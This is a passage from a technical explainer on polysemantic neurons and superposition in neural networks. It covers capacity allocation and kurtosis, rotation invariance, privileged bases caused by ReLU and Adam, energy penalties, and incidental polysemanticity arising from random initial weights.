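The number *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. There are fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the total of these squares plus a bias *b*:

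*y*′ = Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|² *x*ᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ) *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + *b*

The first sum matches the target if |*w*ᵢ|² equals *v*ᵢ for every feature. The target contains no products of different features, so the second sum should be zero, which happens only if all the arrows are at right angles to each other.

With the best bias, the expected squared error is

*L* = (*k* − 1) Σᵢ (|*w*ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

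The two parts correspond to feature benefit and interference in the linear network. The new quantity is *k*, the *kurtosis* of the features, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, extreme values. For a feature *x* with mean 0 and variance 1, kurtosis is the average of *x*⁴. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is nonzero with probability *p*, and then takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, has *k* = 1/*p*, so *k* = 10 means the feature is present a tenth of the time.

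The factor *k* − 1 is the variance of *x*². It grows as features get sparser, and so does the loss from giving a feature the wrong coefficient. The loss from interference stays the same, because the product of two independent features has a variance of 1 whatever their kurtosis. When features are sparse, it is therefore worth accepting interference to get the coefficients nearly right.

For a given capacity *C*, one can work out the best length for a feature's arrow and substitute it into the loss. The feature then contributes

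2(*k* − 1)(1 − *C*)*v*² / (2 + (*k* − 3)*C*)

Without any capacity, this is (*k* − 1)*v*², and with a full dimension it is 0. Half a dimension leaves 2/(*k* + 1) of the error:

| Kurtosis *k* | Error removed by the first half of a dimension | Error removed by the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

Returns increase below *k* = 3 and diminish above it. If two equally important features compete for one dimension, giving it all to one feature leaves the other's full error. Dividing it equally leaves 2/(*k* + 1) of each feature's error, which adds up to 4/(*k* + 1) of one feature's error. Sharing therefore leaves less total error only if *k* is greater than 3.

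At exactly 3, both parts of the loss have a weight of 2. With all importances equal to 1, the formula is twice the one for the linear network, where sharing gained nothing. The first half of a dimension reduces the loss as much as the second, so every way of dividing the budget among equally important features gives the same loss.

A feature's kurtosis depends on both its sparsity and the distribution of its nonzero values. If a feature is present with probability *p* and its values are then spread evenly between two opposite limits, its kurtosis is 1.8/*p*, so the threshold of 3 corresponds to *p* = 0.6. If it takes only two opposite values when present, the threshold corresponds to *p* = 1/3. A feature with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, is practically never zero but has a kurtosis of 6, so in this model it is better to let such features share. Shi and colleagues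 warn against treating the result as a general rule about sparsity, since it depends on the squared activations and on features that average zero.

### Six features and three neurons

The condition of equal marginal gains gives every feature's capacity once we know the importance *t* at which a feature just earns a full dimension:

*C*ᵢ = ((*k* − 1)*v*ᵢ/*t* − 2) / (*k* − 3)

A result above 1 counts as 1, and a result below 0 counts as 0. The capacities must add up to the number of neurons, which determines *t*. Scherlis and colleagues also prove that for any such list of capacities there are arrows that produce it, so the optimal allocation is achievable.

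Take six features, three neurons and *k* = 10. Five of the features have importance 1, and the importance of the sixth varies.

| Importance of the sixth feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

The network drops the sixth feature if its importance is below 10/31, or about 0.32. Above that, the feature shares dimensions with the other five, and its capacity grows at their expense as its importance rises. At an importance of 1.875 it gets a full dimension, and raising its importance further doesn't change the allocation. The other five then have to fit into two dimensions, as in the pentagon.

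When all six features are equally important, sharing the three dimensions equally among them gives a loss of 9.8, while using them for only three features and dropping the rest gives 27. With *k* = 2, dropping three features gives the lower loss, 3 compared with 4 for sharing.

Here the importance *v* is part of the target, so the loss from dropping a feature grows with *v*². In the ReLU model, the importance multiplies the squared error, so the range from 0.32 to 1.875 would be about 0.10 to 3.5 on that model's scale.

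Making the features sparser widens the range of relative importance over which the sixth one shares. For *k* = 100, the range runs from 0.03 to 2.4. The lower limit approaches zero as *k* increases, so the network eventually represents all six features. The upper limit never exceeds 2.5, so a feature at least 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension however sparse the features are. As *k* falls towards 3, both limits approach 1, and at *k* = 3 the sixth feature jumps from no capacity to a full dimension as soon as it becomes more important than the others.

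Even with more features than neurons, the best solution can include neurons that each represent a single feature, as in the experiment with absolute values. But rotation doesn't change capacity, so the calculation shows how much sharing there is in the layer, not whether individual neurons represent several features.

Minimising loss in this model also doesn't determine which features share a dimension. With six equally important features, one optimal solution puts them into three pairs, each with its own dimension. There are 15 ways to form the pairs, and all have the same loss. The loss would favour some pairs over others if certain features rarely occurred together, as Olah and colleagues suggested of cars and dogs. But the model assumes that features are independent, so it can explain why a feature gets half a dimension but not why it shares that dimension with one particular feature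 rather than another.

### How far the result carries over to other networks

Scherlis and colleagues trained networks to check their solution, and the results agreed well with it. They then replaced the squaring with a ReLU and with a GeLU, a smoother relative of the ReLU, and made the same comparison for the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The broad pattern appeared in every case. With low sparsity, features jumped from no capacity to a full dimension, while with high sparsity there was a region in between where features shared dimensions.

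In the quadratic model, a feature's capacity rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature became more important. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, it stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because the features formed opposite pairs. With six features and three dimensions, features in that model shared dimensions even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other, which cannot happen in the quadratic model. With six features and five dimensions, the most important features did get their own dimensions. Whether the most important features get their own dimensions therefore depends on the network.

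One reason for the difference is that the definition of capacity squares the overlaps and so ignores their sign. The sign doesn't affect the loss in the quadratic model, which squares the overlaps too, but it does in a ReLU network. In the two-feature ReLU model, two opposite arrows have a capacity of 1/2 each. Two equal arrows that point the same way, as in McGrath's averaging solution, have the same capacities but a much higher loss when features are rare. The capacities alone therefore don't determine the loss in such a network. One could still draw a returns curve by taking the best arrangement for each allocation, but the explanation would then depend partly on the geometry of the arrows.

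A larger ReLU model differs from the quadratic solution in another way. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained networks with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. The quadratic model divides the budget evenly among features this sparse, but the trained networks did not when their layers were narrow. They represented some features with arrows of nearly equal length and dropped the rest, whose arrows had almost zero length. The represented features still outnumbered the dimensions, so they had to share them. As the layers got wider, the networks represented more features, until they represented all of them.

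Guo and colleagues explain the split by comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from storing it. The first doesn't depend on the layer's width, while the second falls as the layer gets wider and interference shrinks. In a narrow layer, storing everything would create so much interference that the network does better to store fewer features more accurately. Giving a feature a very small fraction of a dimension seems to reduce the loss only slightly in this model, because interference drowns out the feature. Returns would then rise at first and diminish only later, a pattern the quadratic model cannot produce for any value of *k*.

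The features in this experiment were interchangeable, so the loss cannot have determined which ones the network dropped. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent, the network was more likely to represent them.

### What the returns curve has to explain

The argument for equal marginal gains works for any resource with a fixed total, as long as the loss depends on how the network divides it, so it doesn't depend on the formula for capacity. Scherlis and colleagues give a second definition of capacity, which first stretches the activation space until the feature vectors are evenly spread. Under that definition, any set of vectors that spans the space uses the whole budget, so the finding that trained toy models use nearly all their capacity would be true almost by definition. Under the first definition, the finding shows that training spreads the vectors evenly.

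The budget argument alone is general enough to fit either outcome, since it predicts sharing if returns diminish and no sharing if they increase. The explanation therefore depends on the shape of the returns curve. In the quadratic model, the loss and the kurtosis determine that shape, so the argument does explain whether features share. For other networks, the argument risks being circular if we infer that returns diminish from the fact that features share.

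In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether one could change the returns curves so that a network would stop sharing. Scherlis and colleagues replied that sparsity had increased polysemanticity in every model they examined, and that on their account polysemanticity appears only when returns diminish. They therefore hypothesised a fundamental connection between sparsity and diminishing returns. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the networks outside the quadratic model aren't independent evidence for it unless someone measures their returns directly. They also conceded that there was no general way to define capacity across architectures and losses, so it was unclear how to write a penalty that would make returns increase.

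Another reader asked how to find out whether networks trained on real data behave like the model. The authors answered that researchers could apply the method layer by layer, and that anyone who knows the features can calculate the marginal gain of each. The main difficulty is knowing the features. They are usually obvious in a one-layer network with artificial data, but in more complicated settings it is much less clear which features are the "right" or "natural" ones.

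To avoid having to identify every feature, the first reader proposed searching for the single direction with the most sharply diminishing returns, adjusting the loss to flatten its curve, training the network further and repeating. The authors thought this worth trying but doubted that the search would find real features. The marginal gain changes nonlinearly as one feature's direction is blended with another's, so a mixture of several features can have a larger gain than any of them separately. Even in a toy model whose features are known, the search might return a heavily polysemantic mixture because the mixture uses capacity better than the features the model was built from.

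## Why does the sharing appear in single neurons?

The capacity model shows how features divide a layer's dimensions, but not what any one neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues call a layer *basis-aligned* if every feature's arrow lies along a neuron's axis, and they treat this property as separate from superposition. An explanation of polysemantic neurons therefore has to cover how the arrows lie relative to each other and how the whole set lies relative to the neurons. In the simplest toy models, the loss depends only on how the arrows lie relative to each other.

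### Rotating the layer

In the storage model, the hidden layer is linear (*h* = *Wx*) and the output is ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Let *O* be a matrix that rotates the activation space, so that *O*ᵀ*O* is the identity. Replacing *W* with *OW* turns every arrow by the same angle, but

(*OW*)ᵀ(*OW*) = *W*ᵀ*O*ᵀ*OW* = *W*ᵀ*W*

The output for every input is unchanged, and so is the loss. If the next layer has weights of its own, even more transformations preserve the loss. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. One can apply any invertible transformation to them and undo it in the following weights without changing what the model computes, so such a layer has no privileged basis.

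The smallest example is the dog snout and car wheel arrows at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each feature could have its own neuron and the loss is zero, yet both neurons are mixed. The loss is also zero at every other angle, but the neurons are monosemantic only at multiples of 90 degrees. If the initial weights favour no direction and training uses plain gradient descent, all angles are equally likely, so mixed neurons are practically certain.

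With superposition, the loss partly determines how many features each neuron mixes. If four features are stored in two dimensions as two pairs of opposite arrows, each neuron has two features when the pairs lie on the axes and all four when they lie at 45 degrees. No rotation gives each neuron only one. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* describes how this minimum depends on the model. In the storage model, the arrows often form small groups at right angles to each other, so some rotation would leave each neuron with only a few features. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and neurons mix many of them under any rotation.

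The quadratic model also shows that a nonlinear activation function isn't enough to privilege the neuron axes. Its output adds up the neurons' squared inputs with equal weight, and rotation doesn't change that total. For two neurons at 45 degrees,

((*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2)² + ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2)² = *x*₁² + *x*₂²

The two mixed neurons compute the sum of squares as accurately as two clean ones.

### What a ReLU on the hidden layer changes

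Now suppose that the hidden neurons have a ReLU and no bias, and that the output still uses the same weights in reverse:

*h* = ReLU(*Wx*), *x*′ = *W*ᵀ*h*

With the arrows on the axes, the ReLU changes nothing, because the features are never negative. At 45 degrees, the snout alone at strength 1 gives the activations (0.71, 0.71), and the network restores it correctly as (1, 0). The wheel alone should give (−0.71, 0.71), but the ReLU turns this into (0, 0.71). The output is then (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), a squared error of 0.5. The loss is therefore now lower when each neuron represents one feature.

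The squared error on the wheel is sin²θ for an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. This error increases with the angle, so gradient descent would turn the arrows back towards the axes. Researchers usually mean this when they say that an activation function privileges the neuron basis.

The size of the preference depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether the output has its own weights. If it does, it can read the snout as √2*h*₁ and the wheel as √2(*h*₂ − *h*₁). Both readings are exact when only one feature is present. When both are present, the errors are the same as for two features stored on one neuron with opposite signs, so the expected loss is again *p*²/3.

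A bias can remove the preference. At 45 degrees, the first neuron's input ranges from −0.71 to 0.71, so adding 0.71 keeps it from being negative. The ReLU then leaves it unchanged, and the output can subtract the 0.71 afterwards.

| Hidden layer | Loss at 45 degrees, *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0 |
| ReLU, output weights tied to *W* | 0.0017 |
| ReLU, separate output weights | 0.00003 |
| ReLU with a suitable bias | 0 |

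On the axes, the loss is 0 in all four cases. So for rare features, the advantage of clean neurons can be tiny, and other influences, such as penalties or gradient noise, may outweigh it. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

An L1 penalty on the activations also favours the axes when only one feature is present. It has a stronger effect than the ReLU on arrows already close to an axis. At 10 degrees, the penalty is 16% above its minimum, while the squared error from the ReLU with tied weights is only 0.03. But the L1 penalty favours mixing when the features occur together. With both at full strength, it is 2 when the arrows lie on the axes and 1.41 when they are at 45 degrees, where one neuron outputs zero.

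### Other polysemantic neurons without superposition

Arrows at right angles that miss the axes are only one way to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. Sometimes the computation itself requires a mixture. To multiply two independent inputs *x* and *y*, a layer can use the identity

*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Some of these neurons respond to the sum of the inputs and others to the difference, so all of them look polysemantic to a researcher who thinks in terms of *x* and *y*. One could reply that the sum and the difference are the real features. Either way, the layer has only two dimensions of content and no shortage of neurons.

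A network might also represent features non-linearly, so that a feature doesn't correspond to a single direction. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) multiplied all the activations in one layer of an image classifier by a constant. This leaves their direction unchanged, so if features were simply directions, it should make them stronger without changing what they represent. But the network's answer for a picture of a cougar changed to "cheetah". Black and colleagues explain that scaling switches some ReLU neurons in later layers on or off, which changes the linear map applied to the scaled layer. The experiment is only weak evidence that the layer stores features non-linearly, because scaling would switch later neurons even if the features were perfectly linear. The new category was also often related to the old one, which suggests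 that directions carry most of the meaning.

In the most extreme case, a network has no separable features at all. If it had to memorise arbitrary labels for eight items, it could number the items from 0 to 7 and store each number in binary using three neurons. One neuron would respond to all the odd-numbered items, even if they had nothing else in common. Theorists have built networks that store information in this way, but these networks often need extremely large or small weights, which training is unlikely to produce.

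### Activation functions and optimisers

The ReLU calculation suggests that features align with neurons because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this by applying the function along other directions. In one small network trained on images of handwritten digits, a layer of 24 neurons applied tanh, which squeezes its input into the range −1 to 1, along 48 chosen directions instead of the neurons' axes. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions, not the axes. This is good evidence that alignment follows the activation function, though activations can cluster around a direction without that direction having a single meaning.

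*Isotropic* activation functions remove the special directions. They satisfy *f*(*Oh*) = *O f*(*h*) for every rotation *O*, for instance by changing only the length of the activation vector. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) argues on this basis that individual neurons are a product of the functions designers choose, not an intrinsic part of a network. In a network with only such functions, whether a neuron is polysemantic would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

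Other parts of a network besides activation functions also treat the axes differently. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists normalisation, initial weights, penalties and optimisers as other possible causes. The best evidence concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes to the weights.

It comes from the *residual stream* of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. This stream is a long vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Layers do both through weight matrices, so one could rotate the stream and adjust the matrices without changing the model's output. Its coordinates should therefore be no different from random directions. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

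Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured the kurtosis of the values within each activation vector, which should be about 3 if the features point in random directions. It was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors. They then ruled out two explanations:

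- The model's normalisation step depends slightly on the axes. A version without this dependence performed equally well and still had the large coordinates.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis in their residual streams was about 3, so the large coordinates were not necessary for a low loss. By elimination, they suspected that Adam, the optimiser they had used, caused the large coordinates, but they didn't claim to have proved it.

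Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, whatever the coordinate system. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately. If the slopes for two weights are 3 and 1, gradient descent moves the first weight three times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both by almost the same amount. In a rotated coordinate system, the same gradient would have different components, and Adam would take a different step.

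In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same model with 12 million parameters on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't depend on the coordinate system. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed at about 0, even though the model reached the same loss, after roughly 16 times as many steps.

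Two networks with the same architecture and the same loss thus differed in how their representations lay relative to the axes because they were trained with different optimisers. The loss alone therefore does not always determine what single coordinates look like. This evidence comes from one small model, though, and kurtosis measures how uneven the coordinates are, not how many features each one responds to. The residual stream also has no activation function, so Adam may matter less for neurons that have one.

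### Why an energy cost can favour clean neurons

In the ReLU example, a suitable bias made the 45-degree arrangement as accurate as the aligned one. But the bias keeps a neuron active even when no feature is present, which matters if activity is penalised. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) studies such a penalty because neurons in the brain use energy when they fire and cannot have negative firing rates. The paper defines a layer's energy as the average of its summed squared activations.

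Suppose two neurons, whose activations can't be negative, must represent two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one variable, it needs a bias of 1. Its average squared activation is the variable's variance plus the squared bias, 1/3 + 1, so the total for both neurons is 8/3. If the neurons' directions are rotated by 45 degrees, so that each mixes both variables equally, each neuron's input can fall as low as −√2, because both variables can take their extreme values at once. Each neuron then needs a bias of √2, which raises its average squared activation to 1/3 + 2 and the total to 14/3.

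Whittington and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of independent variables with the same variance and symmetric range. If the layer is a linear function of the variables and the total variance of its activations is fixed, each neuron represents at most one variable in every lowest-energy arrangement. Fixing the variance prevents the layer from lowering its energy by shrinking all its activations to zero. The proof sets no upper limit on the number of neurons, so several may represent the same variable.

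In their experiments, a shallow linear network received mixtures of six independent variables. Its hidden neurons specialised only when training required non-negative activations and penalised both activations and weights. Removing any one of these three conditions made the neurons mixed again. In deeper ReLU networks trained with all three, every layer specialised if the inputs were linear mixtures. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones specialised, perhaps because the early layers first had to undo the cubing.

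A penalty that favoured sparse activity did not separate the variables. This agrees with the L1 calculation for features that occur together. For two variables evenly spread between −1 and 1, with activations that can be negative, the average L1 penalty is 1 when each neuron represents one variable and 0.94 when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees so that each neuron mixes both. The penalty therefore slightly favours mixing.

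The requirement that the layer be linear turned out to be essential. Whittington and colleagues originally stated a second theorem, about layers that have to predict data, without assuming linearity. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and the corrected paper gives a counterexample with two variables and four neurons:

ReLU(*u*), ReLU(−*u*), ReLU(*v*), ReLU(−*v*), where *u* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/√2

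In each pair, one neuron represents positive values and the other represents negative values, so no neuron needs a bias. All four neurons respond to both variables, and their energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear layer with output weights of the same total size.

However, the saving comes from splitting positive and negative values, not from mixing. Applying the same split to *e*₁ and *e*₂ themselves gives four monosemantic neurons, also with an energy of 2/3. Minimising energy therefore doesn't favour either clean or mixed neurons in this case, just as minimising loss didn't in the linear storage model.

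### When an efficient layer mixes variables

Variables in real data are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues worked out exactly when mixing saves energy for any finite dataset (*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, 2024). Their layer is linear, has non-negative activations and reconstructs the variables without error. It also has more neurons than variables, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain the mixing.

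The bias again determines which arrangement has the lower penalty. Suppose two variables have a mean of 0, are uncorrelated and range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A single neuron that responds to their sum needs a bias equal in magnitude to the sum's lowest value. If both variables can be −1 at once, this bias is 2 and the penalty is 4. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the penalty is only 1.44, which is lower than for two separate neurons. The two penalties are equal when the lowest sum is −√2.

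The general condition extends this comparison to every possible mixture and accounts for correlations. If even one mixture saves energy, the best layer contains some mixed neurons. The result depends most on whether the data include the corners, which are the combinations in which several variables take extreme values together. If all the corners are present, the best layer keeps the variables apart even when they are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best layer from unmixed to mixed.

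They found the same tendency in non-linear networks. They trained one network on images with a single bright pixel to report which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. When the two answers were independent, the hidden neurons specialised in one or the other, but only if training penalised activations and weights and kept activations non-negative. Removing combinations in which both answers took extreme values made the neurons much more mixed than introducing a similar amount of dependence while keeping those combinations. They also trained recurrent networks to track their position in a room and their distance from a reward. The neurons for the two quantities stayed separate as the researchers increased the share of rooms with rewards in fixed places, and became mixed only when all the rooms had fixed rewards.

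These results make mixed neurons harder to explain when features are independent. Enough data will contain every corner, so the most efficient linear layer with spare neurons gives each feature its own neurons. But it isn't clear how far this applies to ordinary networks. Many have ReLUs and weight decay, but fewer have penalties on activations, and in Dorrell and colleagues' analysis the penalty on activations determines whether variables mix. The theory also assumes perfect accuracy. If the layer can give up some accuracy to use less energy, it ignores very rare combinations, so a corner that is in the data may have no effect.

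Dorrell and colleagues also show how a neuron that represents one concept can appear to represent several. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented only one of them. A researcher who knew about only two of the objects would find neurons that seemed to respond to both, although they represented the third. The same mistake is possible in image and language models, where nobody has a complete list of the features.

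## Can neurons be shared when there are enough for every feature?

The layers that Dorrell and colleagues analysed had more neurons than variables, and the best of them mixed variables only where mixing saved energy. Neurons can also end up shared when sharing saves nothing. In a preliminary online report, *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues trained small networks with at least one neuron for every feature, and some neurons still came to represent two. They call the effect *incidental polysemanticity* because it comes from random initial weights and the course of training, not from a shortage of neurons. A workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, followed in 2024.

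### The model and its three forces

The network is the storage model of Elhage and colleagues without its biases, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx*). It has *n* features and *m* neurons, with *m* ≥ *n*. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Training also includes an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, with weight λ, which pushes the arrows towards the neuron axes.

When feature *i* is present, the hidden activations are simply the numbers in its arrow *w*ᵢ. Its own output is |*w*ᵢ|², which should be 1, and the output for any other feature *j* is ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ), which should be 0. Added up over all inputs, the objective is

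*L* = Σᵢ [ (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |*w*ᵢₖ| ]

where *w*ᵢₖ is feature *i*'s weight on neuron *k*. Gradient descent changes each arrow at the rate

d*w*ᵢ/d*t* = 4(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)*w*ᵢ − 4 Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)*w*ⱼ − λ sign(*w*ᵢ)

Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces:

- Feature benefit lengthens an arrow that is shorter than 1.
- Interference pushes it away from every arrow less than 90 degrees from it.
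- Regularisation, the effect of the penalty, moves each nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, however large the weight is.

### Why the largest initial weight wins

Interference can be left aside at first. Dropping the factor 4, which only rescales λ and the time, the size of a single weight changes at the rate

(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)|*w*ᵢₖ| − λ = (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)(|*w*ᵢₖ| − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)

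The benefit is proportional to the weight, while the penalty subtracts a fixed amount. Weights larger than the threshold θ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. The gap between two nonzero weights of the same feature always widens, so the smaller one never overtakes the larger.

The arrow's length soon settles just below 1 and then changes slowly. The threshold is then roughly Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ² / Σₖ |*w*ᵢₖ|, an average of the weights' sizes that counts large weights more heavily. For a feature with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 on three neurons, the threshold is 0.98/1.6, or about 0.61, so the first weight grows and the other two shrink. As small weights disappear, the threshold rises and the next smallest weights fall below it. The threshold can never exceed the largest weight, so that weight remains and the feature ends up on a single neuron.

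*Incidental polysemanticity* also estimates how long this takes. The number of nonzero weights per feature starts at *m*, begins to fall at about time 1/(λ√*m*), and reaches one at about time 1/λ. With *m* = 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, the number would begin to fall after roughly 300 units of time and reach one after roughly 100,000, where a unit corresponds loosely to one training step.

So each feature goes to the neuron on which it had the largest initial weight, unless interference changes the order. Early in training, interference is spread over many neurons. The initial weights are random, so the product of two arrows is typically about 1/√*m* in size, and half of the products are negative and have no effect. The total force on an arrow is of order *n*/*m*, which is small if neurons greatly outnumber features, but not if the two numbers are equal. But positive products also shrink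 exponentially, which is fast compared with the slow effect of a small penalty.

Interference matters again when two features have most of their weight on the same neuron. If the two weights have opposite signs, the dot product of the features' weight vectors is negative, so the output ReLU sets it to zero and neither weight changes. Lecomte and colleagues call this a *benign collision*. If the signs agree, the collision is *malign* and both weights shrink. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the interference force is 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.29 on the larger and 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.38 on the smaller, so the smaller one shrinks faster. The neuron then stops being a candidate to represent that feature, and sometimes both features.

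### How many neurons end up with two features

Each of the *m* neurons is equally likely to have a feature's largest initial weight, so two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/*m*. In half of these cases the signs are opposite and the collision is benign. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/*m* × 1/2 ≈ *n*²/4*m*

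For 256 features this gives:

| Neurons | Expected shared neurons | Features on a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 512 | 32 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 13% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend, and the constant 1/4 was fairly accurate. There was little ambiguity about which neurons counted as polysemantic, because every trained weight was either 0 or close to 1 or −1.

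The formula works even when there are as many neurons as features. This is slightly surprising because it leaves out what happens after a malign collision, when the losing feature has to move to another neuron that may already be taken. We can account for this by treating each neuron as having a positive and a negative side, each with room for one feature. If the features end up on *n* of the 2*m* sides at random, both sides of a given neuron are occupied with probability of about (*n*/2*m*)², so the expected number of shared neurons among all *m* is again about *n*²/4*m*. This is only a plausible reason for the fit, since Lecomte and colleagues say that they cannot yet predict how the three forces act together.

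With 256 neurons, 64 would have two features, 128 would have one and 64 would have none, so the network would share some neurons while leaving others unused.

Adding neurons reduces the sharing only slowly. The expected number of collisions falls below one when *m* exceeds *n*²/4, which is 16,384 neurons for 256 features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar number for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express another network's activations through neurons of which only a few are active at a time. It proves that with at least *n*² neurons, random initial weights very probably include a separate neuron for each feature that is already focused on that feature. This is not quite the same as ruling out collisions, but in both cases one neuron per feature is far too few when the initial weights are random.

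### A tie between shared and unshared solutions

In this model the loss can be worked out exactly. Take the arrangement with one feature per neuron and a weight of 1 for each. All outputs are correct, so the task loss is 0, and each feature adds λ to the penalty, for a total of λ*n*. Now move the second feature onto the first feature's neuron with a weight of −1. The output ReLU removes the negative interference, so the task loss is still 0, and the penalty is still λ*n*. (The best weights are very slightly smaller than 1 because of the penalty, by the same amount in both arrangements.)

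Every arrangement with at most one feature on each side of each neuron reaches the lowest possible value of the training objective, including the L1 penalty, because the penalty for an arrow of a given length is lowest when the arrow lies on an axis, and the interference term cannot be negative. Some of these arrangements share neurons and others do not, so the random initial weights determine whether neurons are shared.

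In the toy models with too few neurons, undoing the sharing of sparse features would raise the loss. Here, moving one feature from every shared pair to an idle neuron would leave the loss unchanged. So sharing isn't why the network performs well, although gradient descent on the training objective produced the sharing.

Most of the optimal solutions contain some sharing. With two features and two neurons, 4 of the 12 ways to place the features on the four sides put both on the same neuron. With 256 of each, fewer than one in 10⁷⁵ optimal placements has no shared neuron, and with 256 features and 4,096 neurons, only about 2% have none. One might therefore say that the loss predicts sharing, but this prediction comes from counting the solutions and assuming that training picks one more or less at random. The prediction would be the same whether or not sharing had a function, and in this model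 it has none.

Ivanov and colleagues cite the work for a different idea, that a network can efficiently reuse dimensions for features that almost never appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Sharing neurons doesn't save dimensions in Lecomte and colleagues' networks, because other neurons remain idle. Rare co-occurrence also can't explain which features share a neuron, because all pairs of features in the data are equally unlikely to appear together.

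The tie holds in this model but not in every network with spare neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that networks with more neurons than features had a lower loss when more of their neurons were monosemantic.

If two features share a neuron by chance, a small intervention might separate them. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating the neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same input. They would then add a little noise to the incoming weights and train for a few more steps, in the hope that each feature takes over one copy. By their own argument, though, each feature would go to whichever copy the noise favoured. If the noise is independent for the two features, they would land on the same copy about half the time, and one would have to repeat the procedure.

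### Noise instead of a penalty

Lecomte and colleagues report in the workshop paper that noise in the hidden neurons, like the L1 penalty, can produce incidental polysemanticity. In both accounts, random weights assign several features to one neuron, and training strengthens the overlap.

Related work makes it plausible that noise could have the same effect as the penalty. Rylan Schaeffer, one of the paper's authors, reports that adding noise to a network's *inputs* makes its activations sparse across many tasks, datasets and architectures. Analysing ReLU networks, he finds that the noise acts like extra loss terms that favour sparse activity, neurons that are either clearly on or clearly off, and weights that overlap little.

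Noise in the hidden layer can favour the neuron axes only if rotating the noise changes its distribution. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation, so it favours no axes. Noise that is independently σ or −σ on each neuron can favour the neuron axes. If a feature has a single weight of 1, this noise never changes its reading by more than σ. If the feature instead has weights of 1/2 on four neurons, the noise in its reading has the same variance but occasionally reaches 2σ. A noiseless reading of −1.5σ, which should be output as zero, therefore stays negative in the first case but sometimes becomes positive in the second.

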